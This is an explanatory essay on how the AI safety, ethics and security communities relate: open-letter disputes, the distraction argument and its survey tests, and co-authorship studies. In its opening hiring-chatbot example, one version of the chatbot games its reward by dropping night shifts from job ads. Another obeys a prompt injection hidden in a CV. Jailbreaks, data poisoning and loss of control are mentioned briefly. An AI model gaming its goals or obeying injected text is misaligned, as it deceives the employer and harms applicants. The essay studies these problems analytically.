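# How the AI safety, AI ethics and AI security communities compete, complement each other and merge

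## The three communities and the ways they can relate

Three communities of researchers, advocates and officials work on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). People in AI safety study systems that behave in ways nobody intended, and worry above all about catastrophe and loss of human control. People in AI ethics study fairness, accountability, transparency, rights and power in the making and use of AI. People in AI security protect AI systems from attackers, and protect everyone else from attackers who use AI. The three communities often address the same governments and apply to the same foundations for funding. They sometimes hold joint conferences and sometimes accuse one another of bad faith. Funders and legislators need to know whether the three are rivals, partners or a single field in the making, because they have to judge whether supporting one community takes anything away from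 another.

### One chatbot, three complaints

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to interview and rank job applicants. The chatbot might mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods because it learned from the decisions of past managers who did the same. An ethics researcher would ask who loses jobs this way, whether they can contest the ranking, and who at the company is accountable for it. Or the company might have rewarded the chatbot for filling vacancies quickly, and it learned to leave night shifts out of the job description. This would concern a safety researcher because the system acquired a different goal from the one the company intended, and a more capable system with the same defect could do far more harm. Or an applicant might add an instruction to their CV, in white text on a white background, telling the chatbot to rank them first, and the chatbot follows it. Security researchers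 call this prompt injection, and they would ask what else an outsider could get out of the system, such as other applicants' files.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the AI ethics community to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) adds that the community gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. Its two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. Researchers in the community measure disparities between groups, audit systems in use, and interview the people whom a system affects. Many work at universities, but *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay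 on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, mentions Timnit Gebru, who co-led an ethics team at Google until the company dismissed her, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) dates the rise of AI safety to the mid-2000s, when writers began to ask whether an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities, would stay under human control. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and co-authors, turned part of the field towards accidents in ordinary machine learning, such as harmful side effects. The field had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices. Bo and colleagues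 report that critics thought these ties made the field closed and uniform. It has since taken in work on governance and on whole systems. Its researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, train models on human preferences, and monitor the reasoning text that models write before they answer.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to extend an existing collection with work from 35 labs and individual researchers to compare safety papers with those from FAccT and AIES. Much of the debate takes place in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. Many people in the field work for AI companies and non-profits, and others work for universities or, since 2023, government institutes.

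AI security is a branch of computer security and takes most of its practices from that field: threat modelling, penetration testing, cryptography and access control. A security analysis names an asset (such as the model or the applicants' files), an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use. The literature that Lin and colleagues cite gives a rough chronology. By 2012 researchers had shown how to poison the data from which a model learns. In 2015 and 2016 others recovered sensitive training data from models and copied models by querying them. In 2023 researchers described prompt injection through documents that a system reads, which is the CV trick. Several of these papers appeared at general security conferences, such as the USENIX Security Symposium. AI security researchers work for as wide a mix of employers as other computer security researchers do. *AI Risk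 Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has contributors from several universities and from IBM Research, NVIDIA, Sony AI and JPMorgan.

These descriptions fit groups better than individuals. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), and grouped them by type of work rather than community. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on research with human subjects. An engineer who measures bias may therefore have more in common with an engineer who measures deception than with a sociologist who studies bias.

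### Accident or adversary

The usual distinction between safety and security is intent. Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. Security means withstanding deliberate attack, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to what he receives, and if his number differs from hers, noise has corrupted the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who wants to alter the message on purpose, because she also knows the rule and can attach a fresh checksum to her forgery. Alice instead needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k*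 that only she and Bob hold. Unlike noise, Eve can study a defence and adapt to it, so a defence that has long worked against accidents may fail the first time someone attacks it.

By this test, the hidden text in the CV is a security failure and the missing night shifts are a safety failure. The discriminating chatbot is also a safety failure, since nobody attacked it, and Lin and colleagues list biased outputs under safety. An ethics researcher might well object. Bristow and colleagues find it euphemistic to call a biased decision about someone's job prospects a mere "misalignment". Sorting failures by intent also misses some of what ethicists care about. If a company knows its chatbot disadvantages older applicants and keeps it because it is cheap, the harm is neither an accident nor an attack.

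Misuse is also hard to classify. When someone asks a chatbot for working malware and gets it, the case looks like security because there is a deliberate adversary. But the adversary has not broken into anything, the victim is a third party, and one important barrier is the model's tendency to refuse, which developers train with the same methods they use to align a model with human intentions. If the person first has to trick the model into complying (a jailbreak), both the safety and security communities have a claim to the case. Lin and colleagues place misuse in the overlap between safety and security. They count it as a safety matter when the system's own shortcomings cause harm in ordinary use, and as a security matter when someone deliberately exploits the system.

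Official bodies use the word "safety" more loosely. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, provides part of the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the experts sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. These categories roughly cover the subject matter of security, safety and part of ethics, all under the name "safety". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise revises its list of safety priorities, partly because misuse has grown. A budget line or statute with "safety" in its title is therefore weak evidence of which community it benefits.

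### Two senses of security, and one word in Chinese

"Security" is also ambiguous, since it can mean protecting computer systems from attack or protecting a state. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions* uses the second sense, national security. It associates safety with "doomsayers" and ethics with "reformers", while the people who talk of security are "warriors", preoccupied with terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction or with an American defeat in an arms race with China. This scheme leaves out researchers who test hiring chatbots for prompt injection. The two senses overlap when, for example, a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. They conflict when a government wants to keep a software flaw secret for its own spies and a security researcher wants to publish and repair it. It would be a mistake to count a defence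 ministry's whole AI budget as money for AI security.

The sorting is even harder in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) complains that the engineering term "security-informed safety" translates as something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Zhao borrows Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction, in which safety is about the harm a system may do to its environment and security is about the harm the environment may do to the system.

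Zhao also gives an example of the harm this confusion can do. The makers of a self-driving car argue that they have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This security threat defeats the safety argument, but reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask for a better hazard analysis and never for a model of the attacker. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word used for protecting people and premises, for security. Unless that catches on, readers can't tell from the name of a Chinese law or institute whether it deals with safety, security or both, and have to look at the risks it lists.

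### Why "near-term" and "long-term" fit badly

Writers on AI have often described the ethics and safety communities as near-term and long-term camps, respectively. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called this division a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that people who worry about the far future should attend to the present, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could change long-term outcomes. They also argued that people who worry about privacy and bias could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Their argument presents the two camps as needing each other but keeps the near-term and long-term labels.

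Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the labels themselves. They found that authors used them for four different things:

- **Capability:** whether research deals with today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impact:** whether it deals with immediate effects on society or effects much further off.
- **Certainty:** how well anyone understands the problem.
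- **Extremity:** whether it gives priority to very large harms.

Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary separately. If every large employer bought the same biased hiring chatbot, it might shut the same people out of good jobs for decades, which would be a long-term impact of a present capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this combination. MichaelA (2020), a longtermist, was unconvinced, and part of the dispute is about how long an impact must last to count as long-term. In a commentary on *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, MichaelA wrote that "very long-lasting" ought to mean at least centuries, perhaps millions of years, and saw no mechanism by which today's algorithmic injustices would matter for that long.

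The labels also led people to answer arguments that nobody had made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about superhuman AI, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey data in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start working on the problem already.

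Bristow and colleagues reject the terms "near-term" and "long-term" as inaccurate. "Near-term" problems such as discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and failures of control, the standard "long-term" problem, may do serious harm within a decade if they have not done so already. They argue that the real difference is partly that safety researchers think it much more likely that AI will one day escape human control. Safety researchers also tend to count benefits across the greatest number of people, including future people, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst off first. This second contrast is loose because, as MichaelA notes, someone who puts the worst off first could still choose to work on preventing extinction, for instance if death is worse for a person than the injustices in question.

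Since 2020 many people in the field have shortened their timelines, meaning their forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. This has made "long-term" a less accurate label for safety research. A safety researcher who expects such systems within a few years is worried about people alive today, including those whom ethicists want to protect, rather than distant generations. An undated essay from the University of Cambridge, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, recommended a middle band of 5 to 15 years as a "sweet spot" for research, and on short timelines that band already includes systems once expected only in the far future. The evidence also now includes present-day problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute refers to safety incidents that now affect millions of users, and some of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed described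 a shift from hypothetical problems to what happens between AI systems and people.

In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the communities have moved closer on capability and impact, and somewhat closer on certainty. They remain far apart on extremity and on whose interests come first. Shorter timelines may sharpen the disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone observed that people who expect fast progress will find it more urgent to prepare for advanced systems than people who expect time to fix today's problems first. The two sides could also leave each other alone more easily when they planned for different decades than they can now that both want action in the same legislative session.

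### Four relations and how to tell them apart

Most claims about how the communities stand to one another assert one of four relations.

| Relation | Meaning | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | One community's gain in money, attention, staff or legal priority is another's loss | A funder with a fixed budget moves grants from one to the other; legislators drop one community's risks to make room for another's | The new money comes from donors who would never have paid for the other community's work |
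| Complementarity | The communities stay separate, and the work of one makes the other's more effective | A safeguard from one fails without a contribution from the other | Each would do as well alone, or one's safeguards damage the other's |
| Practice transfer | One community adopts a method or document that another developed | Dated documents show who had it first, and the adopters cite them or hire their people | Both took it from an older field, or invented it separately; only the name travelled |
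| Integration | The communities join through shared members, venues, problems, funds or institutions | The same people keep publishing together on problems that need both kinds of knowledge | A shared event has separate sessions; a joint name covers separate budgets |

Competition is the hardest relationship to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms requires an estimate of how much attention those harms would have received without that talk. Hostility is weak evidence of competition, since people can despise a group with which they share no budget. Scholars also disagree about whether to assume competition from the start. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include competition for scarce attention, preparedness and funding in their definition of the divide, while Bristow and colleagues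 treat how far resources are zero-sum as one of the disputed questions.

The technical evidence on whether the three fields complement each other is mixed. Safety can depend on security, since an emergency shutdown mechanism is worth little if an intruder can disable it. But Lin and colleagues also warn that training a model hard against attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. Methods to reduce toxic speech have similarly biased models against marginalised groups, according to a paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed.

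The communities may also mostly ignore each other, a possibility the table leaves out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 ethics and safety papers from 1 to 4, once for how seriously each engages with the other field and once for how far it joins the two fields' concerns. 95.4% scored low on both. Of the other 163 papers, 32 attacked the other field's framing, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without engaging with the other field's positions, and 59 joined them. The scoring is rough. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, agreement with the model was modest at first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. Errors on that scale could easily change the three small counts,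 but probably not the finding that most papers scored low. Robustness against attack, the topic nearest to AI security, was a subject of a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field but of none of the 59 that joined the two.

The same two communities can also compete for one resource while cooperating over another. Bristow and colleagues find that ethics and safety researchers support many of the same policy proposals but argue over who deserves money and attention. Two groups might sign a joint letter for compulsory audits, then submit rival applications to the same foundation. Both could benefit from an audit law, but any money the foundation gives to one group is unavailable to the other. A claim that two communities compete or cooperate is therefore incomplete without a specified resource and period.

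## Open letters and the dispute over public attention

The ethics and safety communities have argued most openly over which AI harms get the attention of the public, the press and legislators. The dispute predates ChatGPT, but few outsiders had reason to notice it before the spring of 2023, when two safety organisations published open letters ten weeks apart and prominent ethicists objected to both.

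### Two letters and a reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a pause if the labs did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute also called for new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media and public money for technical safety research. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, which now has 31,810 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023)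 added that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

An AI ethicist could have written parts of the letter. Of its four central questions, one was about propaganda and another about jobs, while the other two were about nonhuman minds that might replace us and about losing control of civilisation. The letter also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on large language models from the 2021 FAccT conference.

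The paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter before the end of the month, though they agreed with some of its recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as writing that they had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such points. They objected above all to the letter's account of where harm comes from. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, traces the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and argues that regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A six-month pause in training would not help people already harmed by existing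 systems, such as a job applicant marked down by a chatbot.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also complained that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" some people don't have. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement did not commit them to any particular policy, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign.

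Ethicists answered with statements of their own. In June the executive committee of FAccT and more than 250 members of its community urged policymakers to use the tools their research had already produced for designing, auditing and resisting AI systems. VentureBeat noted that the signers included two former White House advisers, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. In Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, Gebru also joined campaigners who complained that technology executives and their public relations departments had for too long defined how the media cover the risks of technology.

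### The distraction argument

Most of these objections draw on one argument, which critics rarely set out in full. It has three premises:

1. The public, journalists, legislators and funders can attend to only so many problems with AI at once.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes attention that would otherwise go to harms already happening.
3. AI companies gain from this, because worrying about a future system costs them less than rules for the products they sell today.

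It follows that anyone who cares about the harms of AI should want to hear less about extinction. Bender and Alex Hanna made a similar argument in Scientific American, contrasting wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software with the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". To support the third premise, critics could cite Altman, who warned the US Senate about AI in May 2023 while his company was selling it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found it ironic that people rapidly commercialising a system would pose as worried about its harms.

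The argument depends on a fourth premise, that the catastrophic risk is tiny or imaginary. If there were a substantial chance of everyone dying, it would be sensible to move some attention to it, even if other causes received less. Meredith Whittaker, an ethicist who called the risk a "ghost story", accepts this premise. Other critics make the weaker claim that the risk is speculative.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes a more careful version of this argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that their organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to the arithmetic of longtermism. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, and hardly anything done about a biased hiring system can compete with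 that. Loi and colleagues reply that the probabilities in such sums are personal judgments rather than observed frequencies, and that dignity and rights don't fit into the sums at all. They think work on accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that will always override the other's concerns.

This objection is stronger against longtermism than against AI safety. Someone who counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and who thinks AI has a several per cent chance of killing them, can reach much the same priorities. Cutting that chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Loi and colleagues could still say that nobody knows the probability, but the dispute would then be about the size of the risk rather than longtermism.

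In 2023 Sætra and Danaher, who write on the ethics of technology, separated two questions that the distraction argument combines. The first is how likely and how bad a particular risk is. The second is about the politics of risk, such as who benefits when people discuss it and whose view of the future the discussion favours. For the first question they recommended ordinary risk management, which a chemical company uses to plan for both a possible spill next month and the slow decline of its business model. A risk table might list extinction as unlikely but enormous in impact, and discrimination as near-certain but smaller. Sætra and Danaher doubted that the fiercest critics would fill in such a table, because those critics think even listing extinction concedes too much.

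The third premise is about the politics of risk and can't show how big the risk is. A warning may be true even if a company finds it convenient. Bristow and colleagues similarly say that companies can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI whether or not the stories are accurate.

### What safety researchers say in return

Safety researchers have mostly replied that attention isn't a fixed quantity. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities. If total attention is fixed, any gain for catastrophic risk is an equal loss for present harms. But warnings about catastrophe might make people more interested in the harms of AI generally, in which case present harms lose attention only if the total grows by less than the attention to catastrophe does. Häggström regards the choice between these models as an empirical question.

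Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He had expected the two camps to accuse each other equally of stealing attention. Safety researchers complained to him that ethicists wanted them to stop talking, but almost never about the ethicists' work. This is useful evidence of how the camps treat each other, but it may be weak evidence of who is right, because people who think they are losing attention have a reason to object that people gaining it lack.

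Bristow and colleagues collected grievances from both sides and found plenty of contempt in each. They describe and reject two stereotypes. The stereotypical ethicist cares about social harms with social causes, dismisses recent progress in AI as hype and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem, believes the hype and thinks competition between companies and countries limits developers' control. Ethicists complain that safety researchers have dismissed bias as a "pet issue". Some, including Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, trace the whole safety agenda to eugenics through a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL (the L stands for longtermism).

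Safety researchers complain in turn that ethicists dismiss the risk of catastrophe with words such as "fetish" and "spicy autocorrect" instead of arguments. Some compare working on bias alone to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. They also say that colleagues who raise the risk in good faith have suffered socially and professionally for it.

Häggström goes further and looks for psychological reasons why ethicists reject the risk, since in his experience they seldom give good arguments against it. This is too quick, because an ethicist may think that the burden of proof is on the people predicting an unprecedented event, and that their arguments fall short of it. But an ethicist who wants the subject off the agenda should explain why the risk is negligible, and a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday", was criticized for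 not doing so. *Nature*'s editors were asking governments to put aside a question that had by then reached the White House and Downing Street, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

### Testing the argument

Bristow and colleagues recommend testing contentious claims wherever possible, and the second premise is a good candidate. The largest test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

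Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks of AI, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

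As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table gives the effects on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted *P* is roughly the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses.

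| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
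| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is in the direction that the critics predicted. It is also the largest in the table, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study did find some sign of distraction. But the third study, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Across its groups, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Häggström cites an earlier experiment by Friedrich that also counts against distraction. In a survey of only 82 people, those who answered questions about AI safety first were more supportive of policies against AI bias.

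Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talking about nearer harms would serve safety campaigners' own interests.

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, used real-world data to check whether that spring's publicity about extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. Google searches for algorithmic bias had gone up, prominent ethicists were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations were still making grants to ethics organisations. Grunewald also fitted a statistical model to the search data. A rise of one standard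 deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were hard to distinguish from zero.

Grunewald admits that his causal model is inaccurate and that foundations may take more than a few months to change course. ChatGPT had also made everything about AI more popular, so ethics might have gained even more without the letters, and its share of public attention could have fallen even as the amount it received rose. The evidence still counts against the most dramatic versions of the distraction argument, in which ethics organisations lose their audience and grants within the year.

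### Why public concern is a poor guide to agendas

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could give every risk the top score. People can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, and though there may be a limit to how many things a person can worry about, five headlines are unlikely to reach it. But a Senate committee with time for only ten hearings has to choose how many to give each risk. An editor with one front page and a foundation with a fixed budget face the same choice.

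Legislators take their cues from companies, donors, advisers and famous scientists as well as voters, and a letter with 350 eminent signatures is an attempt to reach them directly. Even if voters' concern about discrimination stayed at eight out of ten, a committee could cut its hearings on discrimination from six to three because its members found the scientists alarming, or it could instead add five hearings on AI. A survey of voters would not show which had happened.

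Loi and colleagues give an example of influence that doesn't depend on public opinion. In 2022, a fellowship programme of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, placed a fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement doesn't prove that Heinrich neglected present harms, and polls of the public wouldn't show whether he did.

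Two government efforts from the autumn of 2023, both in Grunewald's survey, suggest that whether risks compete for attention depends on the kind of agenda. President Biden's executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, since sections can always be added to an order. Britain's AI Safety Summit had four roundtables on risks, three on subjects related to catastrophe and one on all matters of democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing processes were better suited to those other harms. That may have been reasonable for an international summit, but it is close to what the critics had feared.

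In March 2024, Data & Society (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and other civil-society groups wrote to the US standards agency and its new AI Safety Institute. They worried that emerging concerns could also overshadow well-known harms when officials carried out the executive order, and asked for a broad view of safety. Testing whether this happened would require comparing the institute's staff time and budgets with an estimate of what it would otherwise have done. The survey experiments provide no evidence on this.

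The letters did not always divide the two camps. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, wrote a joint letter supporting three American policies against both present and future harms. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns about companies replacing people at work and about power in unaccountable institutions, both long-standing subjects in AI ethics.

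### From extinction to Anthropic

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further than asking for a pause. Its superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human abilities until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely. More than 134,000 people have signed. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists support at eight AI companies. Six staff members at Anthropic had signed, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but no leader of any of the three. Peng Zhang of z.AI, a Chinese developer, was the only chief executive of the eight companies to sign.

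Whether a company gains from talk of catastrophe seems to depend a good deal on what the people giving the warning want done. Altman and Hassabis had signed a sentence about extinction that required nothing of them, but no leader at either of their companies signed the call for a ban. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, nearly half of them at Anthropic, signed a letter that asked for the ability to slow development if it became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter attracted so many people partly because it asked for groundwork rather than an immediate slowdown and did not spell out the threats.

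The next letter targeted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which has long presented itself as the AI company most concerned with safety. The Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation in its own interest, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, but the share sale still raised over $81 billion.

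The centre had organised the extinction statement of 2023, which Amodei signed. Much of the safety community's activist wing has now signed the statement against his company, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the leaders of PauseAI. Some critics of the safety community signed too, including Torres, who helped popularise the charge of TESCREALism, and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on testing AI systems for social harms. None of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors is among the roughly ninety signatories named on the statement's website, but the site names fewer than a tenth of all signatories.

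The two communities are not coming together here. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also notes the signature of Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos promotes accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. Verdon and PauseAI can't want the same thing to happen next, but they share an opponent and perhaps a dislike of one company holding so much power.

Safety researchers disagree about whether people who fear a dangerous technology should help build it. Anthropic argues that someone will build it anyway, and that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one. A researcher who resigned in September 2026 rejected this reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic know how dangerous the technology is, yet are "locked in a race to get there first". Both sides accept the premise that Whittaker called a ghost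 story. They are competing for staff, political influence and the right to call themselves safe, and their dispute has little to do with how much attention discrimination gets.

The loudest argument in the letters of late 2026 is within the safety community. However, letters are a biased sample because their organisers choose the subject, and the older dispute has continued elsewhere. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides. When Anthropic amended its main safety policy in 2026, safety activists criticised the company because they think it has stopped taking catastrophe seriously enough. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also criticised it, but for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks that from its first safety policy onwards it has worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about its chatbot's ordinary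 errors.

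## Who writes with whom at the research conferences

The author lists of the big conferences are a better record than open letters of whether safety and ethics researchers actually work together. Most researchers in the two communities have never organised an open letter, and many have never signed one. They write papers, usually with several co-authors, and a paper takes months, far longer than signing a letter. One recent study used the author lists to map who writes with whom. Another looked at how authors in each field deal with the other field in print, and a third counted how much each field publishes and where.

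### Sorting 6,442 papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four were general AI and machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, and five covered language processing. The other three were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

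The study used 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "disparate impact". A language model then checked each paper that matched a keyword and kept it only if its main topic was safety or ethics. The study added this step because keywords alone had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics in a trial on 225 papers. The model did much better, and two human annotators agreed with nearly all of its decisions on a sample. The final set contained 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

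However, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords to label the papers. A paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched, divided by the number of keywords it matched from both lists. A score of 1 made it a pure safety paper, a score of 0 made it a pure ethics paper, and anything in between made it mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They then pooled the scores of each author's papers to label the authors the same way. They dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, and linked any two who had written together.

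### Homophily in a network of six people

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, it is the share of links that join two people from the same group.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat work on safety, and Xan, Yas and Zoe work on ethics. Ann, Bob and Cat have all written with one another, which makes three links. Xan has written with Yas, and Yas with Zoe, which makes two more. Ann has also written with Xan, and Cat with Zoe, which makes two links between the groups. Five of the seven links are inside a group, so homophily is 71%.

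To interpret that number, we need to know what chance would produce. Six people form 15 possible pairs, of which three are inside safety, three are inside ethics and nine are across the two groups. If the seven links fell on pairs at random, an average of 40% (6 in 15) would be inside a group. The toy network is therefore a good deal more divided than a random one.

Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% in the real network, meaning that 83.1% of links join authors in the same group. The two groups have roughly equal weight, so this share would be about half if authors ignored field. Links between the groups are therefore about a third as common as they would be by chance. The real network was also far more divided than versions in which Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels or rewired the links.

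### The half who are "mixed"

More than half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) are mixed, rather than pure safety or pure ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right under their own labelling rule.

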